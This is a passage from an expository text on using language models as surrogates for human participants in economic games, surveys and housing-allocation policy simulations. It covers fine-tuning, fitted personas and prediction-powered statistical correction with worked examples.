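|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 19 | 39 | 19 | 19 |
| 18 | 18 | 38 | 18 |
| 17 | 17 | 17 | 37 |

A level-0 player ignores the other player and asks for 20. A level-1 player expects this and asks for 19, a level-2 player expects 19 and asks for 18, and so on. Reasoning more steps ahead is not always better, since asking for 17 pays off only if the other player asks for 18. As *General Social Agents* notes, the game has no equilibrium in which each player settles on a single number. Even if both ask for the minimum of 11, either would do better by switching to 20.

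*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on this game, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, in 1,000 separate sessions each. It compared their answers with those of the 108 people in the original experiment, whose typical request was 17. The more advanced models, apart from GPT-3.5, mostly answered 20 or 19. GPT-3.5's answers covered the whole range and varied more than people's did. All eight distributions differed significantly from the human one.

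The researchers then tried to make the models answer more like people. They told the models to reason step by step, take a deep breath, or play as a human or a rational player. They also wrote the prompt in four languages and added demographic personas based on 143 Americans. None of this reliably brought the answers closer to people's. When given three sample answers, the models mostly copied them, whether the samples were high or low. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained on a large body of human behavioural data, gave varied answers, but they didn't match people's.

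Models answered more like people only when they had data from the game itself. Access to the original paper brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human distribution, though they still differed from it significantly. GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained on the choices and reasons in that paper, was the only model whose answers were statistically indistinguishable from people's. Gao and colleagues say this result is no evidence of how it would play an unfamiliar game.

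Some of the failures were misunderstandings, as the Claude models sometimes assumed that the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more, not less. The models also didn't respond to rule changes as people did, which is more worrying for a policy simulation than the original mismatch. In one variant, a player who asks for 20 also earns the bonus if the other asks for 11. People chose 19 more often in this version, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change their answers, and GPT-3.5 moved towards 12.

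These models are now well out of date, and newer ones may understand the game better. But to stand in for people, even a model that understands the game perfectly has to expect other players to reason roughly as many steps ahead as people do.

### Whether more capable models are less like people

Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4 took fewer steps of strategic reasoning than GPT-3.5, whereas Ji and colleagues had preferred GPT-3.5 because GPT-4 was more strategic, for example in waiting for a better flat. The more capable of two models can evidently look more strategic than people in one task and less strategic in another.

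In the better-known beauty contest game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasoned perfectly and expected others to do the same, they would all choose 0. People's first guesses cluster around 37. Po Han Teo's *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* cites a 2025 study in which advanced models guessed around 18. These guesses imply more steps of strategic reasoning than people's, whereas Gao and colleagues' models took fewer steps than people in the money request game.

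Teo proposes an explanation in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*. People have limited time and attention, so their choices differ from the rational solution in systematic ways. Teo writes this as

y_human = y_strategic + δ

where y_strategic is the rational solution and δ is the human departure from it. A model that has read the solution to a famous game can retrieve it without working it out, so for the model δ is close to zero. Better models would then get closer to the textbook and further from people. Gao and colleagues' memory test fits this account. When they asked the models to recite the instructions of each game, the models were right 75–100% of the time for the beauty contest and almost never for the money request game.

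But some of Teo's own evidence doesn't fit. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the rational solution is to betray the other player, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%, so people were closer to the rational solution than the model was. Training that rewards helpful and fair answers could explain this. If so, developers can move a model away from human behaviour in more than one direction.

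Teo also argues that a model's size determines its depth of reasoning, which stays fixed during a game. The evidence comes from Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In a repeated public-goods game, contributions stayed level or rose at every model size, instead of falling as people's do. The models didn't cut their contributions even when told it was the last round. However, Teo describes a separate study of 25 models in which cooperation collapsed in the last round, so a fixed depth may be a feature of Qwen 2.5 and not of language models in general.

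Tests from the second half of 2026 also gave mixed results. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) covers all 144 basic types of game with two players and two options each. People played less well as the games became more complex, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation was similar, between −0.40 and −0.42, for the study's dense models, which use all their parameters for every word. It was only −0.18 for GPT-OSS, a reasoning model that played almost perfectly. This supports the view that models that play better are less like people, though the evidence comes from a single reasoning model.

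By contrast, additional reasoning made models behave more like people in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), which used a repeated game where a worker can work or shirk and an employer can inspect or not. People's choices best fit the theory that they considered how their own moves would influence the other player. Models usually learned by simple trial and error or didn't learn at all. Prompting them to reason about the other player made them behave more as if they, too, were considering that influence.

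A model's strategic ability also varies from game to game. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) compares models in five games and finds that larger ones are not reliably better players. Llama models were among the best in a game where two firms decide how much to produce, but not in Chicken, where each player hopes the other will back down.

When a capable model makes a mistake, it may be one that few people would make. Zhu and colleagues also tested models in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth. People tend to bid too much, while the four older models bid too little. The newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, missed the best bid by an average of three cents. When the researchers reworded the payment rule without changing its meaning, GPT-5 was unaffected, but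 Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70, largely because it often applied a formula for a different kind of auction.

More capable models seem less like average people where a rule has a known best answer that people often miss, as deferred acceptance does. The evidence doesn't show that this holds generally, and capable models don't simply behave like clever people. In Freer and colleagues' experiment, people who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to rank truthfully, and the odds of a truthful ranking fell by about 10% for each extra correct answer out of 12. Clever people apparently looked for an advantage where none existed, which the most capable models in the auction mostly didn't do.

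The city therefore has to test how a model's strategy changes with the rules. It can't choose a stand-in by size or benchmark scores, and a weaker model won't necessarily make more humanlike mistakes. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) uses hundreds of versions of the money request game, which vary the range of requests, the size of the bonus and the way to earn it. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) instead varies what the model is told about how many steps ahead its opponents think. For their waitlist, the analysts could vary the number of free refusals, the expected wait for another offer and what the applicant hears about other people's plans. They could then check whether the model starts and stops holding out at the same points as tenants do.

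## Correcting a model with human data

A model that fails these tests may still be usable, because the human answers that exposed its errors can also help to correct them. Analysts can fine-tune the model by training it further on people's choices, build personas from records of how people behaved, or leave the model unchanged and use a small human sample to adjust its results statistically. The first two methods change the simulated choices. The statistical adjustment changes only an estimate, such as the acceptance rate, but gives it a margin of error.

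### Fine-tuning on kidney choices

Dickerson and colleagues found that untuned models often disagreed with people about who should get a kidney. They also fine-tuned four smaller models using choices from 132 people. Each person had compared 40 pairs of patients described by age, drinking and number of dependents. The researchers trained the models on each person's first 30 choices, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the remaining 10. In a second version, people and models could also choose to flip a coin. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the person's decision.

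| | Two options, before | Two options, after | With coin flip, before | With coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Small neural network | | 76.6% | | 66.6% |
| Decision tree | | 77.6% | | 64.4% |

Before fine-tuning, the models did little better than guessing between the two patients. Afterwards they favoured lighter drinkers more often and patients with fewer dependents less often, as people did.

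Fine-tuning was less successful at reproducing indecision. The untuned models never flipped the coin. The fine-tuned ones did so fairly often, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. A simulation of housing officers with the same fault could delay about the right number of decisions, but for the wrong families.

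### What the language model adds

The decision tree in this study asked at most four yes-or-no questions, such as whether one patient is much older than the other. It beat Qwen-3-14B by about 12 of the 1,320 test decisions, which is effectively a tie. The tree needs much less computing power, and anyone can see why it made a choice. The language model gave no measurable improvement over the tree for patients described by these three facts.

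Language models did even worse by comparison when predicting a particular person's decisions. Dickerson and colleagues put 20 of a person's decisions in the prompt and asked larger models to predict the other 20. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.5% without the examples to 57.2% with them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 58.5% to 64.2%. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82.4%, so the examples contained plenty of information about the person that the language models made little use of.

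The best argument for the language model is that it can use a written description of a new factor, drawing on what it learned in training. A decision tree fitted to age, drinking and dependents can't use a patient's time on the waiting list, and a tree fitted to an old housing rule can't account for a new penalty. The kidney experiment doesn't test how the language model handles new factors, because the test cases had the same three attributes as the training cases. Adding a fourth attribute to the test cases would show whether the language model has an advantage over the tree.

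*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes evaluating a language model by its equivalent sample size, the amount of human data a simpler algorithm needs to predict as well as the model does. If a decision tree needs data from 60 applicants to predict refusals as well as the model, the model's equivalent sample size is 60. A city with records of 500 applicants would then get better predictions from a tree trained on those records, at least under its existing rules.

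Fine-tuning can also produce worse predictions than prompting alone. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a survey in which 1,466 South Koreans judged the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 74 of these people and simulated the rest, then compared how well each real person and their simulated counterpart told true claims from false ones. The correlation was 0.31 with prompting alone, one claim at a time. It fell to 0.17 when the fine-tuned model wrote its answers as text, but reached 0.37 when the researchers added a component that picked from the fixed answer options.

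### Personas fitted to behavioural data

Researchers can give a model personas based on measured behaviour instead of retraining it. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) tried this with the ultimatum game in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*. A proposer offers a responder some of 100 coins. If the responder accepts, they split the coins as proposed, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse low offers even though this costs them money.

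The personas came from a paid survey of 1,000 Americans that measured 21 traits, including altruism, patience, attitudes to risk and dislike of inequality. Each simulated player received one real person's results, either for all 21 traits or for six of them. Kitadai and colleagues compared the simulated players with people using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other, so a lower figure means a closer match. Unlike the total variation distance, it takes into account that an offer of 10 coins is further from 50 than an offer of 40 is.

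| | Proposer, no persona | 6 traits | 21 traits | Responder, no persona | 6 traits | 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.289 | 0.137 | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.332 | 0.213 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.227 | 0.082 | 0.172 |

The personas helped responders more than proposers. Without personas, the models playing responders accepted almost any offer above 20 coins. Kitadai and colleagues suggest that a responder's choice depends directly on traits such as dislike of inequality, whereas a proposer also has to predict the other player's reaction. A tenant deciding whether to accept a flat is in some ways like a responder, but is more like a proposer if they have to guess whether others will turn down a better flat.

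Adding traits did not always help, as Gemini's results show. The study also lacks a control group of personas with randomly assigned traits. Players without personas all received the same prompt at temperature zero, so little could make their choices differ. Even random traits might have brought those choices closer to people's by adding variety. The traits and the human game results also came from different people, so the study can show that the simulated group resembles a human group, but not that a player given a particular person's traits would choose as that person did.

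### Profiles tested under new rules

*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* tests fitted personas on new people playing under new rules in public-goods games, three-player bargaining over chips, and versions of the money request game. For example, the researchers built the bargaining personas from games with two or three types of chip and tested them on games with four.

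The researchers first listed features of behaviour that earlier research suggested might matter. A language model then scored each player's record from 0 to 10 on every feature for which the record contained direct evidence. Another model played the games using these profiles, and the researchers kept the feature that most improved the match with people in the original games. They added more features only if the match kept improving, and it never improved beyond the second feature.

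In the public-goods games, the best feature was how sharply a player cut contributions after others behaved badly. In bargaining, it was a tendency to propose trades involving many chips, and in the money request game, sensitivity to the payoffs. Some equally plausible features, such as a tendency to make promises about future contributions, made the simulation worse.

The table gives the results under the new rules. A score of 0 means the simulation was no better than an uninformed guess, and 100 means it matched people about as well as a second human sample would.

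| | Public goods | Bargaining | Money request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| Best general-purpose persona | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
| Profile with the best feature | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Profile with all features | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |

This is some of the best evidence that a fitted persona can still work when a game's rules change. A single well-chosen feature did at least as well as a full profile, though the choice of feature depended on the language model. The profiles did not always work in other kinds of game. Profiles from the money-request game lowered the score in the public-goods game to −68.0, far below the score with no profile.

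The money-request result also has a serious limitation for policy simulation. The score of 73.5 comes from pooling requests made under many different payoffs. When the researchers compared each simulated request with people's choices under the same payoffs, simulations without a profile did better than those with one. A profile can therefore get the overall mix of choices right but match choices to the wrong payoffs. A city that relied on the pooled score could predict average acceptance across several waitlist rules but misjudge the effect of switching from one rule to another.

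### Statistical correction

If the city only needs an acceptance rate, it can correct the model's estimate without changing the model. Suppose the model predicts that 80% of 1,000 new applicants will accept an offer. The analysts also run a pilot in which 100 real applicants answer the same question. The model predicts that 78% of them will accept, but only 65% do, so it overestimates acceptance in the pilot by 13 points. Subtracting this error gives

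corrected estimate = 80 − (78 − 65) = 67%

Survey statisticians have long used this kind of estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended the idea to many other quantities and to predictions from any machine-learning system. For an average, the standard error is

SE = √(v_d/n + v_M/N)

where n is the number of people in the pilot, N is the number of new cases, v_M is the variance of the model's predictions for the new cases, and v_d is the variance of the difference between the model's prediction and the person's answer. For yes-or-no answers, v_d is the share of pilot cases in which they disagree, minus the square of the average error.

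If the model disagrees with 27 of the 100 people, v_d is 0.27 − 0.13², or 0.253. The variance of the model's predictions is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, so the standard error is √(0.253/100 + 0.16/1,000), about 5.2 points. The pilot alone has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35/100), or 4.8 points. The correction removes the model's bias, but the estimate is less precise than the pilot alone. If the model disagrees with only 15 people, the standard error falls to about 3.9 points. In this example, the model improves precision only if it disagrees with fewer than about 23 of the 100. Simulating more applicants would barely reduce the standard error. With 27 disagreements, it would still be 5.0 points even if the number of simulated applicants were unlimited.

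Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, address this problem by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the model:

estimate = H_pilot + λ(M_new − M_pilot)

H_pilot is the acceptance rate among people in the pilot, and M_pilot and M_new are the model's predictions for the pilot and the new cases. Setting λ to 1 gives the original correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. When estimating an average, the best λ is the covariance between the model's predictions and people's answers, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the predictions. This gives a λ of about 0.39 for the model that disagrees with 27 people and 0.70 for the one that disagrees with 15.

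| | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 65.0% | 4.8 points | 100 |
| 27% disagreement, λ = 1 | 67.0% | 5.2 points | 85 |
| 27% disagreement, best λ | 65.8% | 4.5 points | 114 |
| 15% disagreement, λ = 1 | 67.0% | 3.9 points | 153 |
| 15% disagreement, best λ | 66.4% | 3.6 points | 171 |

In this formula, the overall level comes from people, and the model supplies only the 2-point difference it predicts between the new applicants and those in the pilot. A model that always accepts predicts no difference, so the estimate stays at 65% with the pilot's standard error. With the best λ, a poor model should not make the estimate worse in a large sample, though in a small pilot the estimate of λ is uncertain.

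### How much people's answers gain

Gains in real studies have been closer to those of the 27% model. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) estimated average calorie intake and answers to two opinion questions, using 100 human answers for each. Without correction, the average error ranged from 35% to 86%, depending on how the models were prompted or trained. Fixing λ at 1 made the corrected estimates less precise than the 100 human answers alone. Tuning λ kept the average error to about 5% at most, and adding the model then helped as much as surveying 1 to 14 more people for every 100.

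Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, propose treating model predictions as extra observations alongside human data. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, report that in the earlier paper's study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions was at most as informative as having 11,275 human decisions. They attribute such modest gains partly to models' errors and partly to people, whose answers to the same question can change from one occasion to the next. They also ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the model's bias reliably still needs the model. The city does not need it if its pilot already settles the decision.

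Other studies try to make better use of the human answers. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) recommends assigning more human respondents to the questions where the model is hardest to correct, and uses past surveys to predict which those will be. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka use predictions as additional measurements within randomised experiments. For the waitlist, the city could randomly assign real applicants to answer under the old or the new rule. It would still estimate the rule's effect from their answers, but use the model's predictions to account for some of the differences between applicants.

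Correcting a model's overall average can leave errors within groups or make them worse. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to the calorie estimates, the error fell in six of the seven groups they examined but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% among women. Similarly, if a model underestimates acceptance among tenants in damp flats and overestimates it among everyone else, subtracting 13 points from both estimates increases the error for the tenants in damp flats. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation in which using a model's labels in a regression produced a bias of roughly 30%, even though 90% of the labels were correct, because the model's errors were related to the variables being studied.

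The correction also leaves the simulated choices unchanged. The analysts could switch randomly chosen acceptances to refusals until the rate reached 67%, but they still would not know which tenants refuse.

### Keeping the data separate

The correction works only if the model has not already learned from the people in the pilot. If it has memorised their answers, its estimated error will be zero even if it is badly wrong about everyone else. This nearly happened in Choi and colleagues' survey. On a scale from 1 to 4, people gave the false claims an average accuracy rating of 2.04. The fine-tuned model that wrote its answers as text gave them 1.57, and the correction, which used the same 74 people as the training, raised this only to 1.58.

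The simplest solution is to use some people's answers for fine-tuning and other people's for the correction. With 1,000 human answers, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes an alternative that wastes less data by using everyone's answers for both. The method divides the sample into parts, trains a model on all but one, and measures that model's errors on the part left out. It then repeats this for each part.

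The pilot must also represent the cases the analysts correct. A 13-point error under the old waitlist rule may be 3 points under the new one, or 25. Subtracting 13 from a forecast for the new rule assumes that the change shifts the model's answers exactly as much as people's, which is what the city wants to find out. To correct that forecast properly, the analysts need some people to answer under the new rule, at least in a survey. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economics, concludes that simulated subjects can amplify a human sample but not fully replace it.

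### New people, scenarios and rules

Any of these remedies can look better than it is when the test data are similar to the fitting data. The kidney experiment used the same 132 people for training and testing. The prompts didn't identify them, so the models couldn't simply learn each person's habits, but the result doesn't show how well the models would predict a different group. The analysts should put all of a person's answers in either the fitting data or the test data.

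Researchers should also hold back some scenarios for testing. If every flat in the fitting data costs between £600 and £800 a month, a model may learn that tenants accept cheap flats without learning how they weigh rent against damp. Testing it on a £500 flat with damp walls might reveal the problem, but testing it on a £700 flat would not.

New rules, such as allowing three refusals instead of one, are the hardest test of a corrected model and the closest to its intended use. Such tests seem to be rare. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with people, and only one of those studies tested the models on new scenarios.

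They also describe a way to choose the rules, in which the researcher defines all the versions of interest and then randomly selects some for people to answer. For instance, the city could combine three limits on refusals, three penalties and four expected waits, which gives 36 possible rules. It could survey people on 18 chosen at random, using 12 for fitting and 6 for testing, with different people answering each set. The average error on the 6 test rules would estimate the error across all 36, though only roughly with so few. It would not estimate the error for a rule outside the list, such as a lottery.

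The analysts should compare the corrected model on these 6 rules with the uncorrected model, a prediction that the rule makes no difference, and a decision tree that uses the number of refusals, the penalty and the wait as inputs. They should look at the test results only once. If they rewrite the personas after seeing a poor score, the 6 rules become part of the fitting data, and they need new answers for the next test.

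## Using simulated choices to compare policies

A city comparing waitlist rules needs to know how often tenants accept flats under each rule and how much that rate differs between rules. Suppose 80% of tenants accept the first flat when it is their only offer, and 50% accept it when they can have up to three offers. The city's analysts try two models.

| | Accept with one offer | Accept with three offers | Effect of the extra offers |
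|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 80% | 50% | −30 points |
| Model A | 95% | 65% | −30 points |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

Model A gets the acceptance rates wrong but correctly predicts how much they fall when the city makes three offers instead of one. If the city now makes one offer, its records show that 80% accept. Subtracting the 30-point drop that model A predicts gives the correct forecast for three offers, 50%. Model B would pass any test of acceptance under the current rule, but it would wrongly predict that extra offers don't affect acceptance.

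Some results depend on the acceptance rates themselves, so they can be wrong even when a model correctly predicts the difference between the rates under two rules. At people's actual rates, filling 700 flats takes 875 offers under the first rule and 1,400 under the second, an increase of 525. Model A's rates give 737 and 1,077 offers, an increase of only 340, so a city relying on them would hire too few people to handle the extra offers.

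### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

A model may give realistic answers but still predict the effects of interventions poorly. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used an experiment on climate change with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Most participants received one of 11 interventions, such as a message about scientific consensus, and the rest received none. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku each simulated every participant's answers, using a profile of the participant and the text of the intervention. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and the number of trees a participant earned in an online task, all converted to a 0–100 scale.

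The language models' answers were 24 to 26 points away from the real participants' answers on average, almost as close as those of two simple statistical models fitted to human data (23 to 24 points). But the language models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, twice the statistical models' error. Across countries, the correlation between the error in predicted answers and the error in estimated effects was only 0.10.

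The most realistic answers came from a prompt that included real answers from six similar people, but this prompt increased the error in the estimated effect for eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, Claude's error rose from 8 to 44 points. Another prompt, which made the models infer a person's values before answering, reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, though analysts who looked only at realism could easily have rejected it.

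The models also exaggerated the link between what people believe and what they do. The correlation between climate belief and tree planting was 0.11 among people but between 0.39 and 0.75 in GPT-4o-mini's answers, depending on the prompt. Similarly, a simulated tenant could refuse a flat because they think the new penalty is unfair, when a real tenant would complain but still take it. Li and Ji tested only small models on one topic, so larger models might do better, but their results are a good reason to test effects directly.

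Researchers often check whether a model's average answers match people's before using it to study the effects of policies. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people and models rated how willing they were to help others in six situations, such as volunteering and recycling. GPT-4o averaged 4.13 on a seven-point scale, close to the average of 4.23 among 104 people. The researchers then added policies such as fines and moral appeals to the prompts, and found that enforced rules raised the models' ratings most consistently. The close match before the policies were added is little evidence that people would respond to the policies as the models did.

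### SRAP-Agent's policy experiments

The public housing study also used its simulated tenants to search for better rules. Under its waitlist rule, tenants join a waiting queue and then move into a selection queue, where they can choose a home. The selection queue holds up to c times as many tenants as there are homes, so with 28 homes and a c of 1.5 it holds up to 42. Each tenant gets up to k chances to choose before returning to the waiting queue.

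Ji and colleagues compared the effect of raising k with predictions from a theoretical model of housing waitlists that Chen and others published in 2018.

| k raised from 2 to | Increase in simulated welfare | Increase predicted by theory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 11.8% | 10.0% |

This compares effects, which a policy simulation needs to predict, and the two sets of figures are fairly close. But neither set comes from observed tenants. Ji and colleagues argued for using language models because, in their view, theories assume too much rationality and information. If real tenants depart from the theory as much as Ji and colleagues suggest, an accurate simulation should too. The agreement shows that the simulation can reproduce a theoretical result, but not whether either matches how people behave.

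The effect of k was also less regular in another of their experiments, with three values of c. Raising k from 2 to 3 reduced welfare by 5.1% when c was 1.2, increased it by 4.1% when c was 1.5, and left it almost unchanged when c was 1.8.

Ji and colleagues then used a genetic algorithm to look for the best rule. The algorithm starts with a pool of rules, keeps those that score well, combines their features and makes random changes, then repeats. Simulating every rule would have taken too long, so a second program, trained on earlier simulations, estimated the scores. The average score rose by about 20% over 50 rounds. The researchers simulated the resulting rules alongside simplified versions of the rules used in Singapore, Beijing and Hong Kong.

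| Rule | Social welfare | Pairs in which the larger family got the smaller home |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for satisfaction | 427.6 ± 12.7 | 221.5 ± 19.5 |
| Optimised for fairness | 425.1 ± 11.9 | 193.5 ± 32.5 |
| Singapore | 420.1 ± 1.9 | 223.0 ± 0.5 |
| Beijing | 409.1 ± 2.4 | 414.5 ± 0.5 |
| Hong Kong | 392.1 ± 19.6 | 275.0 ± 0.0 |

The first optimised rule raised welfare by 1.8% compared with Singapore's policy, and the second produced 13.2% fewer unfair pairs than that policy. Both gains are smaller than the variation reported for the optimised rules, so they could disappear after a few more simulations. Optimisation also tends to select rules that perform better in the simulation than they would in reality. For instance, if simulated tenants are too patient, it will favour rules that make people wait.

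Removing the simulated tenants' memory affected fairness more than optimising the rule did. Under the rule that Ji and colleagues optimised for fairness, removing memory raised the number of unfair pairs from 193.5 to 342. That increase is five times the optimised rule's advantage over Singapore's rule, which produced 223 unfair pairs with memory, though Singapore's count might also rise without it. Adding memory lowered welfare by 6.75, nearly as much as the 7.5 gained by optimising for satisfaction.

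Real tenants have memories, so the version with memory is presumably more realistic, but the researchers still had to decide how that memory worked. Their simulated tenants recalled the five most recent events and the latest summary of older ones. Nobody knows whether the rules would rank the same if tenants recalled ten events, or remembered a bad viewing better than a good one.

In their GPT-4 experiment on housing quality, Ji and colleagues found that nearly all the simulated low-income tenants chose a home when smaller homes kept the rent low, but only half did when better homes cost more. They suggest that governments could shift money from construction quality towards lower rents. It is plausible that poorer tenants care more about rent, but the low-income group was the lowest-income fifth of 51 simulated tenants, or only about ten. A city would also need to know how much quality real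 tenants would give up for lower rent.

### Companies, a planner and three people

*Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas* (2026) used more benchmarks. In its game, companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk. The spending benefits every company, so each has an incentive to let the others pay. Investors choose which companies to fund based on profits and environmental scores. The game lasts ten rounds, each representing a decade.

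GPT-4.1 and o4-mini played the companies and investors. Both language models spent much more on climate protection than profit-maximising agents, which had learned by trial and error to increase their own returns. They also spent more than a planner that controlled all the companies' capital and maximised their total profit. Giving the models a table of costs and benefits reduced their spending, as did removing all mention of climate from the prompt, but they still spent more than the planner.

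Human players also spent heavily and were closer to the language models than to the profit-maximising agents. This suggests that purely selfish agents are a poor model of people in this game, but the human benchmark was a single game with three participants, far too few to establish how much people spend on average.

The study has even less human evidence about effects. When the simulated companies could talk to one another, their spending fell sharply, and some proposed that nobody should spend anything. The human players could not communicate, so the study cannot show whether people would have colluded too. The researchers also gave the simulated investors motives based on a survey of real investors. The simulated investors who saw no reason to invest sustainably held the least sustainable portfolios. Their personas had nearly determined this result, so it shows that the models followed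 their instructions.

The choice of simulated player could change the policy advice. A government that relied on the profit-maximising agents might conclude that companies will do almost nothing without a subsidy or a tax, while one that relied on the language models might conclude that companies need neither.

### Predicting experiments

The best evidence that models can predict effects comes from *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which uses a much larger set of human data: 70 US survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. GPT-4 simulated how Americans would respond under each condition, and the researchers calculated effects from the differences between conditions. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group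 of people. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain the result.

However, Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that GPT-4's estimates of the effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Doubling every prediction does not change the correlation, so the correlation cannot be used to detect this error. If three penalties really raised acceptance by 2, 4 and 6 points and a model predicted 4, 8 and 12, the correlation would be 1. The city would pick the most effective penalty, but might introduce it expecting a 12-point gain when a 6-point gain was not worth the hardship.

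The study also included 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once. GPT-4's correlations were lower there, though comparable to those of expert forecasters.

These results apply only partly to allocation rules. Most of the evidence comes from people who read something and then answered questions, but a waitlist rule changes what applicants stand to gain or lose. Applicants also affect one another, since one tenant's refusal changes the next tenant's offer, while people in a survey experiment usually respond independently. This can distort even a real trial. If half the applicants face a penalty for refusing and so accept more flats, fewer flats remain for the other half, and the difference between the halves is not the effect of penalising everyone.

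Newer models can also forecast effects without simulating anyone. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the results. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers released after its training data ended. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations and its mean error was 0.098. For a flat that 70% of tenants accept, these errors would be about 2.4 and 4.5 percentage points. Small errors were easier to achieve because many of the real effects were small, but Astra's mean squared error was about half that of always predicting no effect.

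The models' 80% ranges were also fairly well calibrated. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the real result 75–83% of the time. These ranges are a more useful measure of uncertainty than the variation between repeated forecasts, which were nearly identical. Vivalt cautions that the studies had unusually detailed plans and may have been easier to forecast than most.

Language models seem to find some subjects harder to predict than others. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) reported 78% accuracy on 276 economics experiments, but found that those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas were harder to predict. All three can matter when a public body decides who gets a flat.

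### How errors build up

Asking a model to predict an experiment's effect can be more accurate than having it simulate the participants. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, tested both methods with eight recent models on 30 classic social experiments, and every model did worse when simulating. When asked for the effect, the best model, GLM-5.3, gave the right direction in an average of 27.6 experiments and the opposite direction in 2.2. When it simulated the participants, it got 19.8 right, reversed 6.2 and found no effect in the other 4.

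Memorization could explain part of this gap, since a model asked about a classic experiment may reproduce the published result from its training data. But adding GLM-5.3's own prediction to the prompt did not significantly improve its simulation. Rewording the shared instructions had a larger effect. The score (the share of right directions minus the share of reversed ones) was 0.45 with the original wording and ranged from 0.22 to 0.59 with other wordings.

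The simulations were also less accurate when an intervention affected the outcome through more steps. The experiments that were easiest to simulate involved one direct choice, and the hardest involved expectations about others or changes that accumulated over generations. This is consistent with errors building up at each step, although the 30 experiments also differ in many other ways. A waitlist with repeated offers and tenants who exchange advice is closer to the harder experiments.

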